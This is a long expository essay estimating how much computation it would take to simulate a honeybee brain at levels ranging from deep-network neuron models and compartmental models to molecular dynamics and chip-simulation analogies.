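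An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function. Networks with more layers can represent more complicated relationships. *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021) reports that the team kept adding layers until the predictions were good enough, which took between five and eight layers and usually about 1,000 units. The network in the 2020 version of the work had seven layers. Given one millisecond in which the cell fired and one in which it did not, it gave the first a higher probability of a spike 99.1 percent of the time. It also accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage.

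Most of this depth came from one kind of channel, the NMDA receptor. An ordinary excitatory receptor opens when a chemical signal reaches it, but an NMDA receptor also needs the local voltage to be raised already, and it stays open for longer. The effect of a spike therefore depends on which other synapses nearby have been active, and when. When the team removed the NMDA receptors from the model cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could predict the cell's output. This shows that the combination of NMDA receptors and branches made the cell hard to copy, since the branches and the other channels were not enough on their own.

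Carlsmith estimated that the network does about 10 million multiplications and 10 million additions per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for one cell. A million such networks, one for each neuron in a bee, would need 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That is about 1 percent of El Capitan's capacity, or the capacity of 200 desktop cards in 32-bit arithmetic. The network consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, so it could use the fast low-precision arithmetic that ordinary brain simulations cannot. If four bits were precise enough, which would need testing, three B200s running at their peak rating could simulate all the neurons.

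### Whether copying measures computing power

Idan Segev, one of the three researchers, told Medical Xpress (2021) that if one neuron needs seven layers and another needs nine, we can use those numbers to compare their processing power, even if one neuron is from a mouse and the other from a human.

But something can be hard to predict without being good at computing. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do everything a supercomputer can. Much of a neuron's exact behaviour could likewise be irrelevant to the animal. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this by training a real neuron on a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that a single neuron could learn such a task.

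The computation needed to copy a neuron also depends on the type of model used. On the count used for Collins's bee, a model neuron with a thousand compartments takes 1.2 × 10⁹ FLOP/s, and the deep network does about 17 times as much arithmetic. The network's arithmetic therefore cannot be a lower limit on the computation a neuron requires. Readers of a forum post by St Jules (2021), *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons*, pointed out that the experiment did not test how many model biological neurons it takes to copy an artificial one, and that this number might be large too. They added that the overhead could shrink when the network copies a whole circuit instead of a single cell.

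The number of layers also depends on the accuracy required. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that four layers did almost as well as seven. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result in which Poirazi and Mel predicted a pyramidal cell's average firing rate with only two layers, one of units for its dendrites and another for its cell body. They did not try to predict single spikes. Whether a bee simulation needs two layers or seven may therefore depend on whether exact spike timing matters to the bee, which could vary between parts of the brain.

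Deep networks may still be useful as replacements for detailed models, even if they are a poor measure of what neurons do. According to a summary on the forum of the company Numenta, the network runs about 2,000 times as fast as compartmental models despite all the arithmetic, probably because it suits modern chips so well. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* (Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan, 2022) describes a different kind of network that also reproduced the effects of NMDA receptors. In the paper's tests, this network boosted inputs that arrived close together in time, much as the detailed model did.

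### From rat cells to insect cells

The pyramidal cell is a poor stand-in for a bee neuron. Insects have no cortex, and pyramidal cells differ even between mammals. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that a model of a human cell could produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes in its dendrites at once, against 14 in a comparable rat cell. A bee neuron would need as deep a network only if its channels and branches interacted in a similarly complicated way, and the result for rats gives little indication of whether they do.

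Work on insect neurons gives some support to both sides. In a study that Collins cites, Günay and colleagues (2015) built a compartmental model of a fruit fly motor neuron, using the shape of a real one. They used it to work out where along the cell spikes begin, which a point neuron model cannot show because it has no separate locations. The cell's shape therefore matters for interpreting the recordings, but a simpler model might still get the timing of the spikes right.

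The neurons that signal without spikes are a clearer problem for standard point models, because a threshold and a reset are the wrong rule for them. If the voltage differs between branches, one such cell can send different signals from different places, which a model with a single voltage cannot represent. A modeller can fix both problems with fairly little computation by leaving out the spikes and adding a compartment for each part of the cell that behaves differently.

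The best example of computation inside an insect neuron comes from a cell in the locust's visual system that responds to objects on a collision course and helps the animal jump out of the way. Carlsmith describes evidence that processes in this cell's dendrites and cell body carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication. A cell that mostly adds up its inputs can multiply two quantities by adding their logarithms and then taking the exponential of the sum. An ordinary point-neuron model would leave this out. Researchers had to study the cell in detail to discover the formula, but once they know it, a few lines of arithmetic may be enough to replace the compartmental model.

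Simple models have also had some success with bees. Collins cites MaBouDi and colleagues (2017), who simulated the honeybee's smell pathway with integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses that change with learning. The results were consistent with how bees learn to tell odours apart. The simulation covered only one kind of learning in one pathway, and other tasks may depend on details it left out.

### How much the extra detail can add

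Dario Amodei, another adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time, suggested to Carlsmith that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can do. Dendrites form a tree, so each branch combines its own inputs and passes the result towards the cell body, without communicating quickly with every other branch. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron with 1,000 inputs, counting one FLOP per addition and 10 FLOP for each nonlinear operation, such as a threshold. A point nearon adds up all the inputs and applies one nonlinear operation, which takes 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each with its own nonlinear operation, the total is 1,120 FLOP. Even with as many nonlinear operations as inputs, the total would be only about eleven times that of the point neuron.

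This understates the increase for a simulation that computes synapses only when spikes arrive, because the branches may need updating at every step. If each neuron in a bee's brain had 100 branches, and each branch took 10 FLOP per millisecond, the branches would take 10¹² FLOP/s in total. That is about 80 times Shor's central estimate for the entire brain, but only 1 percent of the desktop card's peak. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found the tree argument plausible, though the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann did not.

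Synapses could be complicated too. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* summarises Carlsmith's conversations with Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Marblestone thought a synapse might have dozens of internal states, influenced by recent spikes, nearby chemicals and the particular receptors present. His best guess was 10 to 100 FLOP per spike. He said thousands "would be very strange", because a synapse contains a limited number of mechanisms and all of them are noisy. He thought slow changes at synapses might need little computation, but found it hard to rule out that many slow processes, interacting in complicated ways, together need a lot.

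In the stomach circuit of crabs, the activity of the same genes varies a great deal between animals but varies together within each animal. Marblestone took this to mean that much of the molecular machinery exists to keep the circuit working reliably. If so, it matters for how the circuit builds and maintains itself, and much less for what it computes from moment to moment. He was not certain of any of this, and pointed out that better instruments might reveal faster and more complicated processes at synapses.

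Even if he is wrong by a wide margin, the answer about hardware doesn't change for a bee. At Shor's central estimate of 300 million synaptic events per second, 10,000 FLOP per event would require 3 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 3 percent of the desktop card's peak. At Collins's much higher firing rate, it would take all of the card's peak.

### One model for each type of neuron

The harder problem with detailed neuron models is finding the right values for them. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an excerpt from a book by the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung, explains why. A neuron's electrical behaviour depends on which ion channels it has and where they are, and in principle no two neurons are the same. If they varied without limit, nobody could build an accurate model of a brain without measuring every neuron in it.

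Seung's solution is to model neurons by type. Cells of one type tend to behave alike, presumably because their channels are arranged alike, so researchers could build one model per type and reuse it. The Blue Brain project, which simulated pieces of mammalian cortex, built such models with hundreds of compartments for each type. Seung praised the project's neuron models but criticised its wiring, which the project had to generate from statistical rules because it had no connectome of the cortex.

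The saving is large if there are few types. Suppose a bee had a thousand types of neuron. A model with 1,000 compartments per neuron and three conductances per compartment would need 3 million conductance values, compared with 3 billion if every neuron were different. Sharing also saves memory in deep networks that imitate neurons. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million adjustable values, so a separate network for each of a million neurons would need 9.2 trillion, or 4.6 terabytes even at four bits each. A thousand shared networks would fit in 4.6 gigabytes.

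Grouping neurons by type helps much less in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Its roughly 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron, along with its twin on the other side of the body, needs its own model. Seung thought these models might contain more information than the worm's connectome. Types probably help more in a bee, because its roughly 340,000 Kenyon cells make up a large part of the brain and are likely to share a small number of models. But researchers would still have to record from enough cells of each type to fit those models, including rare types that can be very important. For example, the neuron that carries the sugar reward, VUMmx1, is a single cell, and recordings from Kenyon cells would not show how it responds.

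## The case for molecular detail, and what it would cost

Compartmental models treat a neuron's molecules in bulk. They compute what fraction of the sodium channels in a branch are open, but not whether any particular channel is. Some researchers think a faithful simulation has to follow individual molecules, or even atoms.

### Why single molecules might matter

One argument for molecular detail is that memories may be stored partly in the chemical state of molecules. The strength of a synapse depends on how many receptors sit in its membrane and on the chemical state of the proteins around them. The neuroscientist John Lisman argued for decades that one of these proteins, CaMKII, works as a memory switch. It has about a dozen similar parts, and a burst of calcium makes them attach phosphate groups to one another. The parts can then keep each other switched on after the calcium has gone,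 and may pass the state on to new parts that replace worn-out ones. If Lisman was right, a map of a bee's wiring would miss much of what the bee had learned. Drugs that stop bees' cells from making new proteins also stop the bees from forming memories that last for days, so bees do depend on chemistry of this general kind.

Another argument for molecular detail is that a single molecule could sometimes change an animal's behaviour. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations assume that a patch of membrane has so many channels that their random openings average out, which may not be true in a very small cell. Johansson and Århem reported in 1994 that the opening of a single channel could trigger a spike in small cultured neurons. Faisal, White and Laughlin calculated in 2005 that in fibres thinner than about a tenth of a micrometre, channels opening at random would set off spikes without any input. Sandberg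 and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht (2008) in which stimulating one neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed. But a compartmental model can include this kind of chance by using random numbers to open and close each channel, without computing any atoms.

The most general argument is that complex physical systems allow no shortcuts. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist who once ran physics simulations at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said in an interview about AI, "The only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." Liron Shapira discusses the interview in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*. Casado was talking about nonlinear physical systems in general, not about brains. His example was a layer of liquid resting on another of different density. A small disturbance makes the two mix turbulently,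 and after 30 years of work researchers could predict roughly what the mixing would look like but not its details. But some shortcuts work even in his own field. He also said that engineers simulate explosions and crashes very accurately using measured properties of materials, without deriving anything from first principles.

Few specialists in brain emulation think it requires simulating individual atoms. In an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop, most participants thought the right level of detail lay somewhere between spiking point neurons and compartmental models that also track the concentrations of small molecules. Two thought early emulations might need to include the states of protein complexes and their positions in the cell. John Fiala, another participant, thought a simulation would probably have to include at least the concentrations of small molecules, because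 ion channels, messenger molecules, changing protein levels and random release of neurotransmitter at synapses all contribute to what a neuron computes.

### Quantum effects in microtubules

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff hold the more radical view that the brain uses a physical process no computer program can reproduce. Penrose based this on his argument that human mathematical understanding goes beyond anything a program can do. Hameroff suggested that the process takes place in microtubules, hollow protein tubes that form part of a cell's skeleton. In the theory they published in 1996, proteins in many microtubules enter a shared quantum state, which collapses when it reaches a threshold set by gravity. They link each collapse to a moment of consciousness and suggest that this happens about 40 times a second. If they are right, even a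 simulation of every atom on an ordinary computer would not reproduce the brain's activity, because no program could compute how the state collapses.

The physicist Max Tegmark replied in 2000 that such a state could not last long enough. A quantum state like this survives only while it is isolated from its surroundings, and a brain is warm, wet and full of ions. Tegmark calculated that nearby ions would destroy the state in a microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds. It would have to last 25 milliseconds to collapse 40 times a second, which is more than a hundred billion times as long. Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński argued in 2002 that Tegmark had modelled the wrong kind of state, and estimated a lifetime of 10 to 100 microseconds. That is still at least 250 times too short, and they relied on further shielding inside the cell to extend it.

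Hameroff has also proposed that microtubules process information without quantum effects. He assumed about 10⁷ microtubule proteins per neuron, each switching 10⁹ times a second, which gives 10¹⁶ operations per second for one cell. A bee's million neurons would then perform 10²² operations per second. Simulating them at one FLOP per operation would take about 5,600 supercomputers like El Capitan. But nobody has shown that neurons compute this way.

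If quantum states did matter, scanning the brain might be a bigger obstacle than computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that quantum physics limits how well a scan could measure the state to be simulated.

### The atomic budget

In 1999, Casado worked on IBM's Blue Gene project, which set out to build a computer that would use the forces between atoms to calculate how proteins fold. The researchers believed they knew the forces well enough and lacked only the computing power. This method, called molecular dynamics, could in principle simulate a whole brain, and the computing power needed is fairly easy to estimate.

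A bee's brain weighs about a milligram and is mostly water. Eighteen grams of water contain 6 × 10²³ molecules, so a milligram contains 3.3 × 10¹⁹. With three atoms per molecule, that makes about 10²⁰ atoms. Proteins and fats also consist mainly of light atoms, so treating the whole brain as water barely changes the total.

The time steps have to be shorter than the fastest vibrations of the atoms, which take around 10 femtoseconds. Steps of 2 femtoseconds are typical, so simulating one second takes 5 × 10¹⁴ steps.

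At each step, the program adds up the forces on every atom from its neighbours and then moves the atom slightly. Sandberg and Bostrom allow 1,000 FLOP per molecule per step. Using the same figure for each atom gives:

FLOP/s = 10²⁰ atoms × 5 × 10¹⁴ steps per second × 10³ FLOP = 5 × 10³⁷

That is more than 10²⁷ times Shor's central estimate of about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for point neurons. El Capitan would take about 900 billion years to simulate one second of bee brain activity, more than 60 times the age of the universe.

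The figure of 1,000 FLOP is probably too low. *TweTriS* (Tchipev, Seckler and colleagues, 2018) used a program designed for small, rigid molecules, which have comparatively simple forces. The abstract gives peaks of 1.33 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 189 billion molecule updates per second. Dividing the first by the second suggests about 7,000 FLOP per update, although the two peaks come from different tests.

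Today's computers also lack the storage. Three coordinates per atom, at eight bytes each, take up 2.4 × 10²¹ bytes, or 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 billion terabytes). The program also has to store velocities, which doubles the total.

### The largest and fastest runs

Tchipev and colleagues simulated 20 trillion atoms. More recent simulations contain fewer atoms but calculate the forces much more accurately, using machine-learned formulas fitted to quantum-mechanical calculations. *Trillion-atom molecular dynamics simulations with ab initio accuracy* (Suo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.62 trillion atoms on 45,000 chips in China. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of 1.34 trillion atoms of a magnetic material, in a block about three micrometres long. It also lists a 2025 run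 of 1.23 trillion atoms on the American supercomputer Aurora.

A brain is more like water than like a magnet, and water is harder to simulate because its molecules carry uneven charges that act over long distances. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Breaking benchmarks* describes a simulation of 466 billion atoms of water that included these long-range forces and filled 95 percent of the Frontier supercomputer's memory. At that rate, simulating a bee brain would fill the memory of about 200 million machines like Frontier.

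| Simulation | Material | Atoms | Share of a bee brain's atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tchipev and colleagues | small, rigid molecules | 20 trillion | 1 in 5 million |
| Suo and colleagues | – | 1.62 trillion | 1 in 60 million |
| Chen and colleagues | iron-germanium magnet | 1.34 trillion | 1 in 75 million |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | water | 466 billion | 1 in 200 million |

These runs simulate many atoms but cover very little time. Chen and colleagues report 1.82 × 10⁻¹¹ seconds of computing per atom per step in their largest run, so each step took about 24 seconds. At that speed, one step for a bee brain would take 58 years, even if the machine could store all the brain's atoms. Their method needs around 800,000 FLOP per atom per step, partly because it also tracks magnetism. Suo and colleagues report a speed per atom about 1,000 times that of a prize-winning simulation from six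 years earlier. If that simulation was the 2020 winner in Chen and colleagues' comparison, one step for a bee brain would take about two and a half years at Suo and colleagues' speed.

Adding more machines does not solve the problem, because each step depends on the one before. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) reports tests of LAMMPS, a widely used molecular dynamics program, on several of the world's largest supercomputers. With two of the three force models tested, the program reached about 1,000 steps per second for a problem of any size, given enough of the machine. At that rate, simulating one second of bee brain activity would take about 16,000 years, no matter how many processors were used.

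The third model, ReaxFF, allows atoms to form and break chemical bonds, but it never exceeded 100 steps per second. Most standard force models for proteins fix in advance which atoms are bonded, so a CaMKII molecule simulated with one could not attach a phosphate group. A simulation of every atom might therefore still leave out the memory-related reactions that were the reason for including atoms.

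Specialised hardware is much faster for small systems. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) describes a supercomputer built only for molecular dynamics, which can simulate a million atoms for 100 microseconds per day. A million atoms of water form a cube about 22 nanometres wide, roughly the width of the gap at a synapse. Simulating that cube for one second would take this machine 27 years. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *NNSA researchers break the molecular-dynamics timescale barrier with world’s largest chip* reports that a single chip the size of a dinner plate simulated hundreds of thousands of atoms, computing steps more than 450 times as fast as the Frontier supercomputer. No chip of this general kind could simulate atoms in real time, because a 3-gigahertz processor would have to complete about 170,000 steps in each tick of its clock.

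### Levels between neurons and atoms

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain at each of the many levels of description between a compartmental model and a simulation of every atom. Dividing their figures by a million gives rough values for a bee, because a bee brain has about a millionth of the 10¹⁵ synapses they assume for a human brain and weighs about a millionth as much.

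| What the simulation tracks | Human, FLOP/s | Bee, FLOP/s | Bee, memory | El Capitans for a bee in real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes and synapses | 10¹⁸ | 10¹² | 8 GB | 0.0000006 |
| + ion channels and voltages in compartments | 10²² | 10¹⁶ | 10 GB | 0.006 |
| + concentrations of small molecules | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 1 TB | 6 |
| + concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 10²⁰ | 10 TB | 60 |
| + states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 10²¹ | 100 TB | 600 |
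| + where the complexes are in the cell | 10³⁰ | 10²⁴ | 1,000 TB | 600,000 |
| Every molecule's position and motion | 10⁴³ | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ TB | 6 × 10¹⁸ |

The entries are order-of-magnitude guesses. The numbers given for the first human figure multiply to 10¹⁹, which is ten times the figure listed.

A simulation can be useful even if it runs slower than real time. At these rates, El Capitan would take six seconds to compute one second of a bee brain with small molecules included, and about ten minutes with the states of protein complexes. Adding the positions of the complexes would raise that to about a week. The memory needed at that level, 1,000 terabytes, is less than a fifth of what El Capitan has. These times assume that a brain simulation could use the machine as efficiently as a standard benchmark does, which is optimistic.

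The simulation in the last row takes 10¹³ times as much computation as the one above it. A factor of 10⁴ comes from the greater number of objects, and a factor of 10⁹ comes from shortening the time step from a microsecond to a femtosecond. So the evidence that synapses store memories in proteins supports a simulation that needs far less computation than molecular dynamics, because a program can record whether a protein carries a phosphate group without following the protein's vibrations.

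Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power to simulate every molecule in a human brain. Their answer was 2111 if computing became ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, and 2201 if that took 6.4 years. A bee brain would need about a millionth of the computing power, which moves the dates to about 2089 and 2163. The slower rate looks more realistic so far. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote reached 1.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and each tenfold increase in speed from that machine to El Capitan took nearly six years, without allowing for any rise in price.

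### Following molecules at a synapse

MCell, a program for simulating the chemistry of cells, tracks individual molecules but not their atoms. It represents each molecule as a point that moves randomly, as if jostled by water, and may react when it meets a suitable molecule. In notes from 2013, the instructor of a Stanford course proposed using MCell to build detailed simulations of small circuits, based on electron-microscope images and maps of the proteins at synapses. Researchers could test recording methods on the simulated tissue before using them on animals. He advised starting with something much simpler than a cortical column of 60,000 cells.

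We can estimate roughly how much computation this approach would need for a bee. Suppose that a spike releases 5,000 molecules of transmitter at a synapse, and that the program simulates them for a millisecond in steps of one microsecond. Each synaptic event then takes 5 million molecule updates. At 1,000 FLOP per update, that is 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per event, compared with 10 in Shor's central estimate. At 300 million events per second, the total is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 80 percent of El Capitan's speed.

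This estimate counts only the transmitter. A synaptic terminal in a rat's brain also contains around 300,000 protein molecules. Tracking that many continuously at each of a billion synapses would take 3 × 10²³ FLOP/s, and El Capitan would need about two days to simulate each second. The FLOP/s figure may be too high because insect synapses are often smaller, but it is within a factor of about three of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for tracking where protein complexes are.

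### What whole-cell models suggest

Biologists have already simulated most of the known chemistry of a few very simple cells. *Genome-Scale Reconstruction of Microbial Dynamic Phenotype* describes a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with 525 genes. The modellers divided the cell's machinery into 28 modules, such as metabolism and DNA repair, and solved each separately for every simulated second. Simulating one cell division took 10 hours on a cluster with 128 processor cores, about as long as the real bacterium takes to divide.

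If each neuron in a bee's brain needed one such model, simulating the brain in real time would take 128 million cores, about ten times as many as Chen and colleagues used. But a neuron is far larger than a bacterium. JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers cut down to 493 genes, is about 400 nanometres wide, and a bee's brain has the volume of 30 billion of them. Scaling by volume instead of by number of neurons gives nearly 4 trillion cores.

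The first figure is more appropriate if the program can use a single concentration for each substance in a neuron, because a larger cell then takes no more computation. The second is closer if the chemistry varies within the neuron, as it does between synapses. Neither figure accounts for the bee's larger genome, which has more than 10,000 protein-coding genes.

Even for JCVI-syn3A, the chemistry was hard to determine. *Investigation of Genome Biology by Synthetic Genome Engineering* describes how Zaida Luthey-Schulten and colleagues simulated the cell's metabolism, growth and use of genes over a full cell cycle. They had evidence for 98 percent of its enzyme-catalysed reactions, but found 30 essential genes with no known function. Researchers then had to infer what those genes did from their sequences and the likely shapes of their proteins. Our knowledge of a bee neuron would have many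 more such gaps, which faster computers would not fill.

Molecular dynamics has only just reached this scale. *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell* (Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues, 2023) describes a coarse-grained model of the whole of JCVI-syn3A, in which each bead represents a small group of atoms. *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy* (2026) presents a version half as wide as the real cell, with about an eighth of its volume, to keep the computation manageable. This version contains 7,193 proteins.

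In the usual version of this method, one bead stands for four water molecules, or 12 atoms, and the time steps can be about ten times as long. If each bead took as much computation as an atom, simulating a bee brain would require about 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP/s instead of 5 × 10³⁷, and El Capitan would take about 7 billion years to simulate one second.

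## Does simulating a system require simulating its atoms?

No existing computer could simulate a bee brain atom by atom, but this matters only if a good simulation has to include every atom. Computer chips are a useful test case because engineers understand them at every level, and programmers have simulated the same chip at different levels of detail and measured how fast each version runs.

### One chip at two levels

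The 6502 is a processor from the 1970s that powered many early home computers and games consoles. It usually ran at 1 MHz, or a million clock cycles per second. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps the chip's parts in step. Most emulators imitate the 6502 at the level of instructions. They track the numbers in memory and in the registers, the chip's few internal storage slots. When a 6502 program calls for an addition, the computer running the emulator adds the two numbers.

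The Visual6502 project worked at a lower level. Its members chemically removed the chip's packaging, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how the transistors connect. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) puts the number of transistors at 3,510. The simulation treats each transistor as a switch and each wire as high, low or floating. Whenever an input changes, it recalculates the circuit until no wire changes state.

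The Visual6502 wiki gives speeds for early versions of this simulation, and Steil's *perfect6502* gives the speed of a later, heavily optimised version. For comparison, Crookes's *PiTubeDirect* describes an instruction-level emulator that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

| What the program simulates | Running on | Speed | Compared with a 1 MHz chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors, with animation | web browser, 2010 | 1 Hz | 1,000,000 times slower |
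| Transistors | web browser, 2011 | 250 Hz | 4,000 times slower |
| Transistors | C program, 2010 | 1 kHz | 1,000 times slower |
| Transistors | high-end processor, 2020 | 33 kHz | 30 times slower |
| Instructions | Raspberry Pi | 292 MHz | 292 times faster |

Emulators that translate whole blocks of 6502 code into a desktop processor's own instructions have reached the equivalent of 15 GHz on simple programs. That is about 450,000 times as fast as the best transistor-level simulation, on broadly similar hardware. If the 2020 processor used for that simulation ran at about 4 GHz, it took 120,000 of its own clock cycles to simulate each cycle of the 6502, or about 35 per transistor.

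Parallel hardware removes most of the slowdown. Peter Monta converted most of the transistor map into logic gates and loaded them onto an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The FPGA ran at about 50 MHz and simulated the 6502 at 1 MHz, fast enough to replace the processor in an original Atari console and run Space Invaders. An ordinary computer simulated the same design at about 4 kHz.

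Ingo Korb then ran a standard test suite on this version, which passed on every official instruction but failed on 16 that the chip's designers never supported. According to the wiki, these instructions cause essentially analogue behaviour, so a model made mostly of gates gets them wrong. The 6502 can therefore be simulated accurately at this higher level only when it runs the programs its designers intended. A full electrical simulation might get the unsupported instructions right too, but a user in the forum discussion *Transistor level emulation* doubted that simulating the whole chip this way would be useful. The alternative is to find the few situations where exact voltages matter and simulate only the parts involved.

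### The same calculation for a modern chip

The gap is much larger for a modern AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose that a program simulates every transistor in steps of one picosecond, a trillionth of a second, and that each step takes 100 FLOP:

8 × 10¹⁰ transistors × 10¹² steps per second × 100 FLOP = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s

That is roughly 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or ten billion times what the chip delivers. Simulating the chip this way in real time would take more than 4 million supercomputers like El Capitan. On Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, 10²⁵ FLOP/s is also about ten times what a bee brain simulation would need if it included the position of every protein complex.

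The time step has to be this short because a modern transistor switches within a few picoseconds, even though the chip's clock ticks only about two billion times a second. The 100 FLOP is a guess at the operations needed to compute a transistor's current from the voltages around it, and accurate engineering models need more. The calculation also ignores the wires. But it updates every transistor at every step, although most are idle at any given moment and a cleverer program could skip them. The total could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

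Treating the transistors as simple switches would take much less computation. Steil's program uses 35 operations per transistor per clock cycle. At that rate, the total is about 5 × 10²¹ operations per second, which is still five million times the chip's own output.

So simulating a system's parts can take billions of times as much computation as the system performs. Simulating an H100's transistors would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, but 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the chip, so anyone who judged its abilities by the first figure would overrate it by a factor of ten billion. Carlsmith makes a related point about brains. It is easier to show that some amount of computing power is enough to match a brain than to show that it is necessary, because the most efficient way to do a task may not resemble the brain's way.

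Engineers designed chips to have a clean higher level, so the example does not prove that brains have one. A logic gate that receives a slightly wrong voltage puts out a nearly correct one, so small errors do not build up. The clock also gives signals time to settle before the next step. Spiking neurons resemble gates in that an input just above the threshold triggers a full-sized pulse. But brains have no clock of this kind, spike timing can vary continuously, and some insect neurons do not spike.

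### When a higher level is enough

A higher-level description is enough for a simulation if its next state depends only on its present state, its inputs and chance. In symbols:

Z(t+1) = F(Z(t), I(t), θ, noise)

Z is the higher-level state, such as the voltages of all the neurons, and I is the input. θ (theta) is the set of parameters, the numbers through which lower-level detail enters. They must stay fixed or change slowly by a rule that the simulation includes. The noise may also come from the lower level, but its probabilities must not depend on lower-level detail that Z and θ leave out.

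A sodium channel consists of thousands of atoms, but the Hodgkin-Huxley equations represent it with a conductance and a few rates. The strength of a synapse is a parameter that changes slowly. If that strength depends on whether the protein CaMKII is switched on, the simulation needs a rule for how neural activity switches CaMKII on, but not the positions of its atoms.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, give a precise version of this condition. Let X be the detailed, lower-level state. The higher level then has informational closure if:

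MI(past of Z; future of Z) = MI(past of X; future of Z)

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The equation means that a complete record of the lower level would not improve predictions of the higher level. Rosas and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to causal closure, which means that you can control the higher level by setting higher-level variables alone. *Emergence* (2025), a review, uses software as an example of causal closure, because changing a program's code reliably controls the computer, whatever its individual electrons are doing.

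*Software in the natural world* uses a gas in two connected chambers as an example. At each step, the model picks one molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If 30 of 40 molecules are in the left chamber, the chance that the left chamber loses one is q × 30/40, no matter which 30 they are. A program can therefore track only the number of molecules in the left chamber, which has 41 possible values, and ignore which of the roughly one trillion possible arrangements the molecules are in. It will predict that number just as well.

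Now suppose that one molecule moves half as often as the others. The count is no longer enough, because the odds also depend on where the slow molecule is. Adding its location as a second variable fixes this and raises the number of states only to 80. Similarly, a neuron's voltage alone does not determine whether it can fire again just after a spike, but a second variable for its recovery supplies much of the missing information. A bee model that tracked only the average activity of groups of neurons would lose VUMmx1, the single cell that carries the sugar reward signal, unless the modeller gave that cell its own variable.

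Some networks can also be simulated at a level above single neurons. Rosas and colleagues show this for the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is either on or off and the synapses store a set of patterns. The input to each neuron depends only on how closely the network's current activity matches each stored pattern. If a network of 1,000 neurons stores 50 patterns, a program can predict how these matches will change by tracking 50 numbers, one per pattern, without simulating any neurons. This works because a formula sets the strength of every synapse from the stored patterns, but nobody has shown that a bee's synapses follow such a formula.

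The theory is hard to apply to data from large systems, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, so modellers cannot yet use it to choose a level for simulating a bee. Exact closure is also unlikely in a brain. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) describes a more practical standard, in which the higher-level description only has to capture the behaviour of interest within a chosen tolerance.

### Gaps between scales

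Sandberg and Bostrom suggest scale separation as a physical reason why such levels might exist. When two processes differ enough in size, energy or speed, the details of one may not affect the other. In a laser, vast numbers of atoms interact with light, yet a model of only the light's overall patterns of oscillation can accurately predict how these grow and fade. Turbulent fluids like those Casado described lack this separation. Eddies of every size affect one another, so predicting the large ones requires simulating the small ones too.

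*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* suggests several levels at which a brain simulation might be able to leave out finer detail. A simple rule for a synapse's effect on signals might replace its detailed chemistry, or concentrations might replace the movements of single molecules. The report considers it less likely that a simulation could model groups of neurons without modelling each neuron. Its plan for emulating brains assumes that at least one such simplification is possible somewhere between atoms and behaviour, and it says that emulation would be infeasible otherwise.

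The speed of a process suggests whether a simulation can leave it out. About a hundred billion of the fastest atomic vibrations fit into a single spike, so they plausibly average out. But the gates of ion channels take from a fraction of a millisecond to several milliseconds to open or close, which is about as long as a spike. A modeller who wants to leave the gates out therefore has to show that a simpler rule produces the same spikes.

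### Exact histories and typical behaviour

Whether a level of detail is enough also depends on what the simulation has to reproduce. An emulated bee may turn left at a different moment from the real one, so it does not have to match every spike and turn. It only has to make each choice about as often as a real bee would in the same situation. Similarly, counting molecules in the gas model gives the right probabilities but cannot predict the exact sequence of moves in one run.

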